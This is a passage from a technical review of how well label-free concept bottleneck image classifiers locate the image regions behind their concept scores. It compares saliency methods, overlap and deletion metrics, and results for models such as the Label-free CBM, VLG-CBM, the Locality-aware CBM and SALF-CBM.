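If a network ends in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM provably highlights only locations that raised the score. Grad-CAM can also highlight locations that didn't, but it produces the same map as HiResCAM when average pooling comes before that layer. This flaw therefore doesn't affect the usual concept layer, though it can affect CBMs whose score comes from attention or from several layers above the grid.

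Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested CAM-based methods on a network that cannot use the bottom of the image. They slightly shortened a VGG-16 network and fixed at zero all the weights that connect the lower 9 of the last grid's 14 rows to the classifier. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, had no influence on the network's output. After training on ImageNet, the network had the right class among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time. They then built test images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the part the network couldn't use, so that there was something there to highlight.

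Grad-CAM and related methods still highlighted much of the unused area. The researchers also prove that, for a simple untrained network with enough filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't blank, including in the half that the network ignores. This kind of test is especially useful because we know the right answer from how the network was built. With an ordinary CBM, a map that misses the beak could mean either that the model ignores the beak or that the map is wrong.

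### From cells back to pixels

Even an exact map of cells is not an exact map of pixels. The area of the image that can influence a cell is its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width for a network with a single path from input to output:

r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · Π_{i<l} s_i

Here k_l is the filter width in layer *l*, and s_i is the stride of layer *i*, the number of positions its filter moves at each step. Three layers with filters of width 3 and a stride of 2 give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pixels.

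The receptive field grows quickly in real networks. The documentation of the accompanying software, *receptive field*, lists a width of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, the backbone in Jeon and colleagues' experiments. Their images are 224 pixels wide, so each of the 49 cells can draw on the entire photograph, but a map drawn over the photograph shows each cell as a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels.

In practice, pixels near the centre of the receptive field affect a cell much more than those near the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve, because central pixels reach the cell through many more paths. In a linear network with 20 layers, filters of width 3 and equal weights, the receptive field is 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation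 of the influence is only about 3.7 pixels. The width of the full field grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the width of the area with real influence grows only with the square root of that number.

This makes the maps more believable than one would expect from the figure of 483 pixels. But Luo and colleagues also found that the area of real influence grows during training, and their results are averages, so a distant pixel may still matter in a particular photograph. In the masked VGG network, for example, the classifier ignored 64% of the cells in the last grid, yet only 24% of the image was out of reach, because the remaining cells drew on pixels far below their own position.

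### Measuring the overlap

Once the map has a threshold, the comparison with the annotation is simple counting. Let *B* be the highlighted area and *M* the annotated box or mask. Jeon and colleagues use three measures:

- Inclusion is the share of concepts for which *B* contains the annotated point.
- IoU is the intersection over union of *B* and *M*, which CHILI also uses.
- REP is the area of overlap divided by the area of *M*, so it shows how much of the box the map covers.

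*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds Compact IoU, which divides the overlap by the highlighted area *B* alone. It measures how much of that area is in the right place.

The table compares four possible maps on a 14 by 14 grid (196 cells), with a box of 20 cells around the wing.

| Highlighted area | Cells | Cells in the box | IoU | REP | Compact IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the wing and some surroundings | 40 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
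| The whole bird | 80 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The whole image | 196 | 20 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One cell on the annotated point | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

The last three maps all have an Inclusion of 1, and the first does too if the point is among its 15 cells. A map of the whole image therefore gets perfect Inclusion and REP without locating anything. Compact IoU gives that map a low score, but gives a single cell a perfect one. IoU penalises both extremes, but it can't easily distinguish a rough map of the wing from a map of the whole bird. Highlighting the whole bird is the more worrying error in a CBM, because if every concept does so, the maps don't connect any concept to its own part.

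IoU also depends on the size of the part. For a beak that fills 4 cells, the map of the whole bird would score 0.05 instead of 0.25. On a 7 by 7 grid, a beak 15 pixels wide and high is much smaller than one cell, so even a map that highlights only the correct cell has an IoU of about 0.22, before any smoothing. An average IoU of 0.3 is hard to judge without knowing which parts were tested and what a perfect map on that grid would score.

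The choice of measure can change which model looks better. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that one model had a slightly higher IoU for its concept maps and another had a higher Compact IoU. They also weight all the overlap measures by classification accuracy, so two models with equally good maps can get different scores because one recognises more classes.

### The threshold

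Jeon and colleagues keep every part of the map above half its maximum value. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to draw boxes around objects, they kept only the largest connected area above 15% of the maximum. Both choices are reasonable, but they can give very different results for the same map.

Suppose that in the first row of the table, the 15 cells in the box have values of about 0.9 (and one of 1) and the 25 cells outside it have values of 0.3. At a threshold of 15%, the map keeps all 40 cells and the IoU is 0.33. At 50%, it keeps only the 15 cells in the box, so the IoU rises to 0.75 and the Compact IoU to 1, but the cells outside the box still supply about 36% of the positive contributions.

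Measuring the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the box avoids this problem because it needs no threshold. Furby and colleagues used a measure of this kind for their playing cards. The pointing game also needs no threshold, but it checks only whether the map's highest value lies on the object, so it can't detect a large contribution from elsewhere.

### Blanking out the part

In a deletion test, Jeon and colleagues set all pixels in the box to zero and compare the concept score before and after. They first pass each score through a sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. They then report the ratio of the two values, which should be low, and their difference, which should be high.

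The sigmoid makes the result depend on the scale of the raw scores.

| Raw score before | Raw score after | Sigmoid before | Sigmoid after | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 77% | 0.22 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 88% | 0.12 |

In the first two rows, blanking the part lowers the raw score by 2, but the model in the second row looks as if it hardly uses the part because the sigmoid is almost flat at high values. The third row doubles the raw scores of the first. A model could double its concept scores and halve the weights in its final layer without changing any class predictions, yet its ratio would rise from 77% to 88%.

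This matters when comparing a Label-free CBM with VLG-CBM. VLG-CBM learns from yes-or-no targets through a sigmoid, so the scale of its scores is meaningful. The Label-free CBM is trained with a similarity measure that does not depend on scale, so applying a sigmoid to its scores is somewhat arbitrary. A fairer measure would be the change in the raw score divided by that concept's standard deviation across images, which would be the same for the first and third rows.

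A photograph with a rectangular hole in it is also unlike anything in the training set, so the score may change because of the hole's sharp edges rather than the missing beak. If the zeros are raw pixel values, the hole is black, and a black patch at the front of a bird's head may look like a black beak. Blanking a large part, such as a wing, removes much of the bird, which could lower almost any concept score.

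These effects can raise or lower the result, so a single number for the blanked part means little without a comparison. For comparison, Raman and colleagues also blanked unrelated parts. Trying several fill colours helps too.

### Keeping only what the map highlights

Average Drop, Average Increase and Average Gain use the opposite operation. They multiply the photograph by its saliency map, which keeps the highlighted area and darkens the rest. Let *p* be the model's probability for the full photograph and *q* its probability for the masked one. In their usual form, the three measures are averages over all images of

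- Drop: max(0, p − q) / p
- Increase: 1 if q > p, otherwise 0
- Gain: max(0, q − p) / (1 − p)

If *p* is 0.60 and *q* is 0.45, the drop is 0.25, and the increase and the gain are both zero. If *q* is 0.80, the drop is zero, the increase is 1 and the gain is 0.50, half of the largest possible improvement.

None of the three measures needs annotations, which is convenient for label-free CBMs, but the first two can easily give a useless map a good score. Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method, produces a map that leaves almost the whole photograph visible. The probability then hardly changes, so the drop is close to zero, an excellent score. If *q* is 0.601, the image also counts as a full increase, although the gain is only 0.0025. Zhang and colleagues prefer Average Gain for this reason.

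They call Average Gain the most reliable measure of locality faithfulness when there are no annotations. By their definition of locality faithfulness, the map's own concept must score highest on the masked photograph. This requirement seems too weak. If a model computes "black beak" from the wings, a good map of the score highlights the wings. Masking then keeps the wings, so the score stays high or rises and the model passes. Average Gain can show that a map has found the region the model uses, but not that this region is the right one.

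It also didn't help much in practice when Zhang and colleagues used it to decide which concept scores to correct first in an intervention.

### Whether the saliency maps themselves are reliable

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known tests of saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both cases.

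Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the test because their maps changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients on the way back through the network, produced maps that barely changed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Some of these maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

As the researchers randomised successive blocks of layers, the signs of the Integrated Gradients values changed almost at once, but the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks. The method multiplies gradients by the pixel values (minus a baseline), so shapes in the image also appear in the map. This may explain part of the whole-bird outline in the "wing pattern" maps by Margeloiu and colleagues.

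A map can pass these tests because it changes with the model's weights, and still be wrong every time. Grad-CAM passed them, but in the VGG experiment it highlighted the part of the image that the model didn't use.

In CLIP's vision transformers, the score comes from the class token, so the patch tokens after the last layer don't affect it and their gradients are exactly zero. A Grad-CAM map therefore has to use an earlier layer, where information from the patches can affect the score only after attention carries it to the class token. As a result, the score can no longer be simply divided into cells.

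Zhang and colleagues report that Grad-CAM gave unreliable maps for two CBMs built on ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer. The maps often covered the entire image or missed the object, even when the prediction was right. But Zhang and colleagues judged this from examples, and a correct prediction doesn't prove that the model used the right region. The maps may be wrong, or the models may depend on most of the image. Repeating the VGG experiment on a transformer, with some patches prevented from affecting the score, would help distinguish the two explanations.

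Some newer transformers produce their own maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one built to give patch-level explanations and applies the random-weights test to it. Randomizing the weights changed the maps strongly, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model really uses. The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but it can't establish that the model uses those regions.

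### What would support a claim of correct localisation

A convincing test would combine maps with changes to the photograph. The table shows invented raw scores for "black beak" from three models that give a photograph of a crow the same score before any changes.

| Photograph | Score from the beak | Score from the wings | Score from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Beak blanked out | 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
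| Equally large patch of wing blanked out | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Beak unchanged, other parts taken from a white bird | 2.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Blanking out the beak identifies the model that uses only the wings. But the score of the model that uses both also falls sharply, so this test alone could make that model look well localised. The last row shows that it isn't, because the beak is still black and only the first model's score stays high. The patch of wing is a control that shows how much the score falls just because part of the bird is missing.

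The maps are still useful for finding which wrong region a model uses. A fair comparison should test every model on the same concepts, with human labels that record whether each part is visible. REP and Compact IoU should be used together, because a map can easily score well on just one of them. A map of the whole bird gives a baseline for both. For backbones other than a pooled convolutional network, the saliency method should first be tested on a case where the answer is known, as with the masked VGG network.

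The test set should also include photographs in which the part is out of view, and the concept's score should be lower on them. Overlap can't be measured in these photographs because there is no visible part to compare with, but they are natural and need no blanking. Jeon and colleagues test overlap and blank out the part, but they don't test a control patch, exchanged surroundings or hidden parts.

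## How often existing label-free models use the wrong region

Jeon and colleagues ran their map and deletion tests on two existing models, the Label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues and VLG-CBM. On bird photographs, the highlighted area missed the right part for 35% of the concepts tested in the Label-free CBM and 46% in VLG-CBM. On car photographs, the rates were 62% and 79%, respectively.

### The models and the photographs

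The study covers four datasets: CUB (200 bird species), a subset of ImageNet (398 kinds of animal), Stanford Cars (196 car models), and Fitzpatrick17k (16,577 photographs of skin diseases).

All models started from the same concepts. For the birds, the researchers listed 12 parts, such as the eye, the wing and the tail, and asked GPT-4o which colours, patterns and shapes each part could have. GPT-4o then picked the descriptions that fit each species. This produced concepts like "barred white tail", which name a part that a person can mark on a photograph. But the Label-free CBM applied its own filter during training, so it lost some of the concepts the other models kept.

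Both models used a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers also fine-tuned it on the classes of each dataset except the ImageNet animals. They then trained only linear layers on top. Since the two concept layers receive the same features, any difference in the image regions they use should come mainly from their training targets and losses.

The third model, LaBo, has no concept layer from which to make a Grad-CAM map, so the researchers checked only whether its concepts were present.

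The map test covered 300 photographs per dataset (100 for the skin diseases). For each photograph, it used only the concepts in the top ten (top five for the ImageNet animals) that GPT-4o had leniently judged to be present.

### How often the map covers the part

The table gives Inclusion (how often the highlighted area contains the marked point) and average IoU, both in percent.

| Dataset | Label-free CBM, Inclusion | Label-free CBM, IoU | VLG-CBM, Inclusion | VLG-CBM, IoU |
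|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 65.3 | 28.3 | 53.8 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet animals | 56.9 | 26.3 | 54.8 | 23.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 38.3 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 11.7 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin diseases | 86.6 | 35.3 | 64.8 | 22.1 |

VLG-CBM did worse on all four datasets, although its targets come from a detector that draws a box around each concept. On the car images, its highlighted area contained the right point for only one concept in five. Many of the car concepts describe small parts such as grilles and headlights, which may be why both models did so badly there.

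The skin results look best, but that test is easier because the correct location is always the lesion, whatever the concept. A map can't fail by highlighting the wrong part of the lesion, whereas a map for "black beak" in the bird test fails if it highlights the wing.

When Jeon and colleagues repeated the test on all of CUB with its human labels, Inclusion was 59.8% for the Label-free CBM and 51.2% for VLG-CBM, and IoU was 29.7% and 26.6%, respectively. The gap is a little smaller than in the main test.

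### What happens when the part is gone

Blanking out the part changed the concept scores little. On the birds, the Label-free CBM kept 87% of its score on average and VLG-CBM kept 90%. On the ImageNet animals, they kept 94% and 99%. The table shows the average drop in the post-sigmoid score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 0.110 | 0.086 |
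| ImageNet animals | 0.059 | 0.013 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.037 | 0.073 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 0.164 | 0.104 |

The maps are stronger evidence than these results that VLG-CBM is the worse of the two models. On the cars, VLG-CBM's maps covered the right part about half as often as the Label-free CBM's, but its scores fell about twice as much.

Much of the gap on the other datasets may also come from the sigmoid, which flattens changes in high scores. On the birds, the Label-free CBM's average score fell by 0.110 and kept 87% of its value, which implies that it started at about 0.86. The same calculation gives 0.90 for VLG-CBM. In raw scores, before the sigmoid, the Label-free CBM fell from about 1.8 to 1.1 and VLG-CBM from about 2.1 to 1.4, a drop of 0.7 in both cases. On the skin photographs, both dropped by about 1.0. These estimates are rough because they treat each average as if it came from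 a single photograph, and the two models' raw scores aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that the two models depend on the right part to a similar and fairly small degree.

### Right concept, wrong place

VLG-CBM names concepts that are in the photograph much more often than the Label-free CBM does. The researchers had GPT-4o check the main concepts for 1,000 photographs per dataset. On CUB, the bird dataset, 68% of VLG-CBM's main concepts were present, compared with 45% for the Label-free CBM. According to CUB's human labels, the figures were 55% and 24%.

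A user needs the concept to be present and its score to come from the right part of the image. The last column below multiplies the share of concepts present by Inclusion to estimate the share of a model's main concepts that meet both conditions.

| Dataset | Model | Concepts present | Inclusion among those | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | Label-free CBM | 45% | 65% | 29% |
| | VLG-CBM | 68% | 54% | 37% |
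| ImageNet animals | Label-free CBM | 58% | 57% | 33% |
| | VLG-CBM | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| Stanford Cars | Label-free CBM | 59% | 38% | 23% |
| | VLG-CBM | 69% | 21% | 14% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Label-free CBM | 47% | 87% | 41% |
| | VLG-CBM | 50% | 65% | 33% |

Of the ten main concepts behind a bird prediction, about three or four are both present in the image and highlighted in roughly the right place. By this count, VLG-CBM is the better model on the birds and the ImageNet animals because it identifies many more concepts correctly. The estimate errs on the high side for both models, since GPT-4o was lenient and a highlighted area can contain the right point while also covering other parts.

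A model can list the right concepts just by recognising the species, without using the right image regions. LaBo's results on the birds show how much this can help. Only 46% of the concepts with the highest CLIP scores were present. Ranking the concepts by contribution instead raised the share to 73%, the highest of the three models. The photographs and CLIP scores were the same, but the weights moved concepts typical of the species up the list, and most photographs of a species show what is typical of it.

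VLG-CBM relies less on this effect. When the concepts were ranked by score alone, 64% of its main bird concepts were still present. Its main concepts also included more of the concepts that GPT-4o had listed for the species and then found in the photograph, at 40% compared with 14% for the Label-free CBM.

Another group's results partly agree. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) compares models on concept accuracy. On the birds, VLG-CBM came just behind the paper's own method, which learns from 340 images with concept labels. On other datasets, VLG-CBM was up to 37 percentage points behind, so its accuracy may not extend far beyond birds. The comparison doesn't measure which image regions the scores come from.

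### Why a detector's labels might lead to worse maps

VLG-CBM discards the coordinates of the detector's boxes, so there was no strong reason to expect better maps from it. But that doesn't explain why its maps are worse than those of a model that imitates CLIP. Nobody seems to have tested any of the possible explanations on these two models.

The models were tested on different concepts, because each was tested only on its own main ones. If the Label-free CBM's filter removed mostly beaks, eyes and other small parts, its remaining concepts are easier to locate. Comparing the two models on concepts that both kept would show whether this explains the difference in their results.

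Another is that VLG-CBM's labels follow the species too closely. Its detector searches a photograph only for the concepts listed for that species, so any feature that identifies the species helps predict them. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found such an effect with human labels. Each cell in their network received input from only a 33-by-33-pixel patch, so they could trace every score to an exact place. When all photographs of a species shared the same labels, the score peaked near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With separate labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. The head is especially useful for telling species apart, so with species-level labels the model also used it to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail.

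This could apply to VLG-CBM, but CLIP's scores also vary with the species, so it's unclear which model it should hurt more. One could test this by having the detector search every photograph for every concept and then retraining VLG-CBM.

The size of the highlighted area may also matter, particularly for the skin diseases. REP, the share of the marked box that the highlighted area covers, was 46% for the Label-free CBM and 26% for VLG-CBM on that dataset. If every photograph matched the averages, the size of the highlighted area, as a multiple of the box, would be

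REP / IoU + REP − 1

This gives a highlighted area of 0.76 times the box's area for the Label-free CBM and 0.46 times for VLG-CBM. About 60% of the highlighted area would lie inside the box for both models. VLG-CBM's maps may therefore be in nearly the right place but smaller, which lowers Inclusion and IoU. On the birds, the highlighted areas are 0.70 and 0.65 times the box's area, so size explains much less of the gap there.

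### How far to trust the numbers

Jeon and colleagues had their own model to promote, and they retrained the competing models themselves. They chose the competing models' settings by class accuracy alone, but also considered explanation quality when choosing settings for their own. This mostly affects the comparison with their model, which they also trained differently. They had no obvious reason to favour the Label-free CBM over VLG-CBM.

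The retrained Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM also classify birds about as well as the originals, with accuracies of 73.2% and 76.5%, against 74.3% and 75.8% in the original papers. The retrained LaBo did much worse than the original, at 73.1% instead of 81.9%, perhaps partly because the researchers left out its method for choosing concepts.

The samples are small but large enough for most of the comparisons. With 300 photographs, an Inclusion near 60% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way in the worst case, where all the concepts in a photograph succeed or fail together. The two-point difference on the ImageNet animals could easily be chance, but the differences on the birds and cars probably aren't. The margin is wider for the skin diseases, which have only 100 photographs, but the gap is also larger, at 22 points.

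A more serious problem is that the study doesn't report how a random map or a map of the whole object would score, which makes it hard to say how good an Inclusion of 65% is. The estimate of 0.65 to 0.70 box areas suggests that the typical highlighted area on a bird is smaller than the part's box, so most maps probably don't cover the whole bird. An area of that size would rarely contain the right point if placed at random, so both models seem to have learned something about where parts are, at least on birds.

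The maps are coarse, so IoUs below 30% also exaggerate the error for small parts. The deletion test doesn't depend on the grid, but it has no control patches.

### What other measurements add

Saralajew and colleagues did include such controls, though in models trained on human labels. In one of these, a concept embedding model, blurring the right part of a bird lowered its concept score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was only 0.017 more than blurring a random area and 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. The blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, even though the concept scores hardly moved. If label-free models behave the same way, much of the small drop that Jeon and colleagues measured would come from general damage to the photograph.

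For raw CLIP scores, which LaBo uses, the closest evidence is the test by Kazmierczak and colleagues. The average score was almost the same whether or not the part was visible. The test doesn't show which pixels CLIP used instead.

Zhang and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with masks of individual attributes in RIVAL-10, a dataset of everyday objects and animals with 18 attributes. The post-hoc CBM had an average IoU of 6.2% with a ResNet-50 backbone and 4.7% with a vision transformer. Both scores are far lower than those of the label-free models, but the attributes, masks and scoring differ, and Grad-CAM may be unreliable on the transformer. The attributes also came with human labels, so this is at best indirect evidence about label-free CBMs.

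*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. Its method, EZPC, multiplies CLIP's image vector by a matrix with one column per concept. Each column starts as CLIP's embedding of the concept's name. Training then adjusts the columns, without human concept labels, so that the concept scores reproduce CLIP's own class predictions.

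The location test used photographs of indigo buntings and two concepts. It applied the concept matrix to each of the 49 patches in CLIP's last grid and compared the resulting map with a mask of the bird. The strongest patch was on the bird in 96.7% of the photographs for "a blue-gray body", but in only 1.7% for "a red face", which the species doesn't have.

The mask covers the whole bird, so the test doesn't show whether the map peaked on the right part. A map for "a blue-gray body" that peaked on the head would pass. A map that always peaked in the middle of the photograph might also pass, because the bird is often there. Even for this concept, only 51% of the map's total activation was on the bird.

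The comparison with "a red face" doesn't help much. The method sets negative values to zero, and the map for this concept is nearly blank, so the position of its strongest patch is meaningless. The 1.7% mainly shows that buntings get a low score for "a red face", which means the method correctly judges that the feature is absent. A better comparison would use two concepts that are both present on the bird, in different places.

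The map also leaves out the attention weights that CLIP uses to combine the patches, so a bright patch may have contributed little to the actual score. In addition, the concepts may have drifted from their names. In a model that Ozdemir and colleagues trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the average similarity between a concept's column and the embedding of its own name was 0.65. They take this as a sign that the concepts kept their meaning, but the names of two different concepts had a higher average similarity, 0.69.

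*Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) reports an average IoU of 58.3% for the heat maps of its model, SALF-CBM, on 4,276 ImageNet photographs. This test also uses whole-object masks, which outline the object that gives each photograph its class. A good score therefore shows that the maps separate the object from the background, but not that they find the object's parts.

A limited search of papers up to October 2026 found no independent repeat of Jeon and colleagues' measurements, and no version of them with a newer encoder or detector. Saralajew and colleagues cite the deletion results but didn't rerun the test. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the Grad-CAM maps of two other CBMs on skin lesions and chest X-rays as coarse and too broad, but bases this on selected examples. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized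 Attention* (2026) reports 85.4% accuracy on the birds for DOT-CBM, which uses the newer image encoder DINOv2, but gives no figure for how well DOT-CBM locates concepts.

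## Methods that tie each concept to its region

Several newer methods try to make each concept score depend on the right part of the photograph. Some train the concept layer with a separate target for each location. Others divide the photograph into regions before scoring any concepts, or learn the concepts from small patches. Most use no human concept labels, so they get location information from CLIP, a detector or a segmentation model, and inherit those models' errors. CHILI, which reweights CLIP's attention heads, needs masks of the concepts and barely improved the scores for bird parts.

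### Matching each concept to a prototype's map

The Locality-aware CBM of Jeon and colleagues is trained in a new way but computes a class in the usual way. It averages a 7 by 7 grid of features, then applies a linear concept layer and a linear final layer.

The researchers cut each training photograph into 49 overlapping crops, one per cell of the grid, and use CLIP to score every concept on every crop. The bird photographs are 224 pixels wide, and their crops are 56 pixels wide. A crop of a crow's beak contains little of its wings, so the wings can't raise the score for "black beak" as easily as in a whole photograph. The method uses these scores only to shortlist the seven highest-scoring concepts for each cell.

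Each concept also has a prototype, a learned list of numbers as long as the feature list of one cell. With F_i for the features in cell *i* and p_k for the prototype of concept *k*, their similarity is

M_ik = cos(F_i, p_k)

In each cell, the method turns the similarities of the seven shortlisted prototypes into weights that sum to 1 and takes the weighted sum of those prototypes. It averages these sums over all cells, and an extra linear layer predicts the class from the average. The error of that prediction, L_aux, trains the prototypes. If "black beak" is shortlisted mostly in cells over black beaks, its prototype should come to resemble the features of a black beak.

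The loss that carries location compares two maps for each concept. One shows how much each cell influences the concept score s_k:

V_ki = Σ_d F_id · (1/N) Σ_j ∂s_k/∂F_jd

Here *d* runs over the features and *j* over the *N* cells. This is the Grad-CAM map before negative values become zero, so V_ki is cell *i*'s share of the score. The other map, M′_k, contains the prototype's similarities. In each cell, the method keeps only the three most similar shortlisted prototypes and gives all the others negative values, so that they count for almost nothing. The loss is

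L_local = Σ_k KL( softmax(V_k) ‖ softmax(M′_k) )

The softmax turns each map into positive numbers that sum to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero if the two results are identical and grows as they differ more. The total loss is L_class + α · L_local + β · L_aux, where L_class is the usual penalty for a wrong class. For the birds, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1.

A small example shows how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose a 2 by 2 grid has the beak in the top left cell and a wing in the bottom right, and the prototype's map for "black beak" is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) after the softmax. A neuron with the same map has a loss of 0. A neuron that uses the wing, with the map (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), has a loss of 0.6 · ln 7 ≈ 1.17, even if both neurons give the photograph the same score.

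However, the softmax compares the cells only with one another, so this loss doesn't fix the concept's total score. Shares of (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −3, −3, −3) give the same map, but the first adds up to a score of 4 and the second to −8. Neither of the other two losses contains a target for whether a concept is present, so the model has to learn this indirectly, from the class labels and the shapes of the maps. It still learned this fairly well, as GPT-4o found 77% of the model's main bird concepts in the photographs, compared with 68% of VLG-CBM's. For cars, the figures were 65% and 69%.

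### Better maps or larger ones

The table gives the model's results in percent. The fifth column shows how much of the concept score remained after the researchers blanked out the part.

| Dataset | Inclusion | IoU | REP | Score kept | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 72.4 | 29.7 | 51.2 | 79 | 75.2 |
| ImageNet animals | 82.4 | 28.6 | 70.1 | 88 | 83.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 71.6 | 30.4 | 53.2 | 82 | 79.3 |
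| Fitzpatrick17k, skin diseases | 84.6 | 36.9 | 49.9 | 66 | 50.2 |

Inclusion was much higher than with the Label-free CBM on the animals (up from 57%) and the cars (up from 38%). It rose less on the birds (up from 65%) and was two points lower on the skin photographs. By the same rough multiplication as before, about 55% of the main bird concepts were both present and highlighted in roughly the right place, compared with 37% for VLG-CBM.

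But IoU rose by only one or two points on the birds and the other animals, while REP rose by 14 points on the birds and 29 on the other animals. This suggests that the highlighted areas grew. The averages imply that the typical area was about 1.2 times the size of the part's box on the birds, up from 0.7 for the Label-free CBM, and about 2.2 times on the other animals, up from 1.0. The share of the highlighted area inside the box fell from about 53% to 42% on the birds and from 43% to 33% on the other animals. A larger area is more likely to contain the marked point, so some of the gain in Inclusion probably comes from size alone.

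The method did better on cars, where the share inside the box rose from about 36% to 42%, although the areas also grew. When Jeon and colleagues repeated the bird test with human labels, the share was about 50% for both models, and Inclusion was 76% for their model and 60% for the Label-free CBM.

Training shaped these maps directly, so deleting the part is a more independent test, and its results are more modest. On the birds, 79% of the score remained after deletion, compared with 87% and 90% for the two earlier models. The raw score, before the sigmoid, fell by about 1.0 instead of 0.7. On the cars, it also fell by about 1.0, twice the drop for VLG-CBM. The model depends more on the right part than the earlier models do, but most of a typical score remains without it.

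One possible reason is that the loss constrains cells, and each cell can contain information from the whole photograph. Training also changes the backbone, so the network could reduce the loss by moving information about the wings into the beak's cell. Huang and colleagues added two losses to their prototype model to prevent this kind of shift, but the Locality-aware CBM has no equivalent losses.

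The comparison with earlier models has another weakness, because Jeon and colleagues trained their own network end to end but only the linear layers of the other two models. They report no run without the localisation loss, so part of the improvement could come from training the backbone. They did test different crop sizes and shortlist lengths. Crop size mainly affected the extent of the maps. Reducing the crops from 56 pixels to 32 lowered REP from 51% to 44% but hardly changed Inclusion.

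They also tested whether the prototypes fit the right parts. At each annotated point, they checked whether any of the ten prototypes most similar to the features there had a concept that names the part. At least one did for 66% of the points on the birds, 70% on the animals and 84% on the cars. If each of the 12 bird parts had equally many concepts, ten randomly chosen prototypes would include the right part about 58% of the time, so the bird result would be only about 8 percentage points better than chance.

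The method is three to four points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, which reached 78.3% on the birds and 83.5% on the cars. Training needs CLIP scores for 49 crops per photograph, or about 25 million crops for the ImageNet animals, though the finished model doesn't use CLIP. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits CLIP's biases and that CLIP isn't designed to identify fine details.

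### Drawing a red circle around each location

*Show and Tell* gets local scores from CLIP without cropping. Its model, SALF-CBM ("spatially-aware and label-free"), relies on an earlier finding that drawing a red circle on an image makes CLIP's embedding reflect mainly what is inside the circle. Benou and Riklin Raviv make 49 copies of an image, each with one circle of radius 32 pixels at a different point of a 7 by 7 grid. CLIP encodes each copy, and the similarity between the copy and a concept's name becomes the target for that concept at that point.

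The concept layer is a 1 by 1 convolution, which applies the same linear weights to every cell of the backbone's feature map. It has as many weights as an ordinary concept layer, but it produces a map for each concept instead of a single number. Training maximises the cosine cubed similarity from the Label-free CBM, now computed for every cell:

L = −Σ_m Σ_hw sim( q[m,h,w], p[m,h,w] )

For concept *m* and the cell in row *h* and column *w*, p is the list of CLIP's scores over all training images and q is the list of the layer's outputs. The model then pools each map into one number and passes it to a sparse final layer.

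This loss contains information about location, but a model can achieve a low loss while using little of it. Each list covers one cell across many photographs, so the loss never directly compares two cells of the same photograph. Suppose CLIP's score for "black beak" on a crow is 0.28 with the circle on the beak and 0.27 with the circle anywhere else, while its score on an egret is 0.20 wherever the circle is. The crow then scores far above the egret in every cell, so a concept layer that responds to crows in all 49 cells would match these targets almost perfectly.

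How often this happens depends on how strongly the circle affects CLIP. The rest of the bird stays visible, which helps CLIP recognise a small part in context but also lets the species raise the score everywhere. Jeon and colleagues make the related objection that SALF-CBM can't determine which concept is most likely to be present in a given region. This makes sense because the loss ignores the scale of each concept's scores, so a score of 2 for "black beak" isn't directly comparable to a 1 for "black wing".

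SALF-CBM loses little or no class accuracy. It scored 74.4% on the birds, about the same as the Label-free CBM, and 75.3% on ImageNet, where the Label-free CBM had 72.0%. With a final layer that isn't sparse, it reached 76.3% on ImageNet, slightly more than the network it started from. The preparation takes a lot of computation, because CLIP has to encode 49 copies of each ImageNet training photograph, or about 63 million images.

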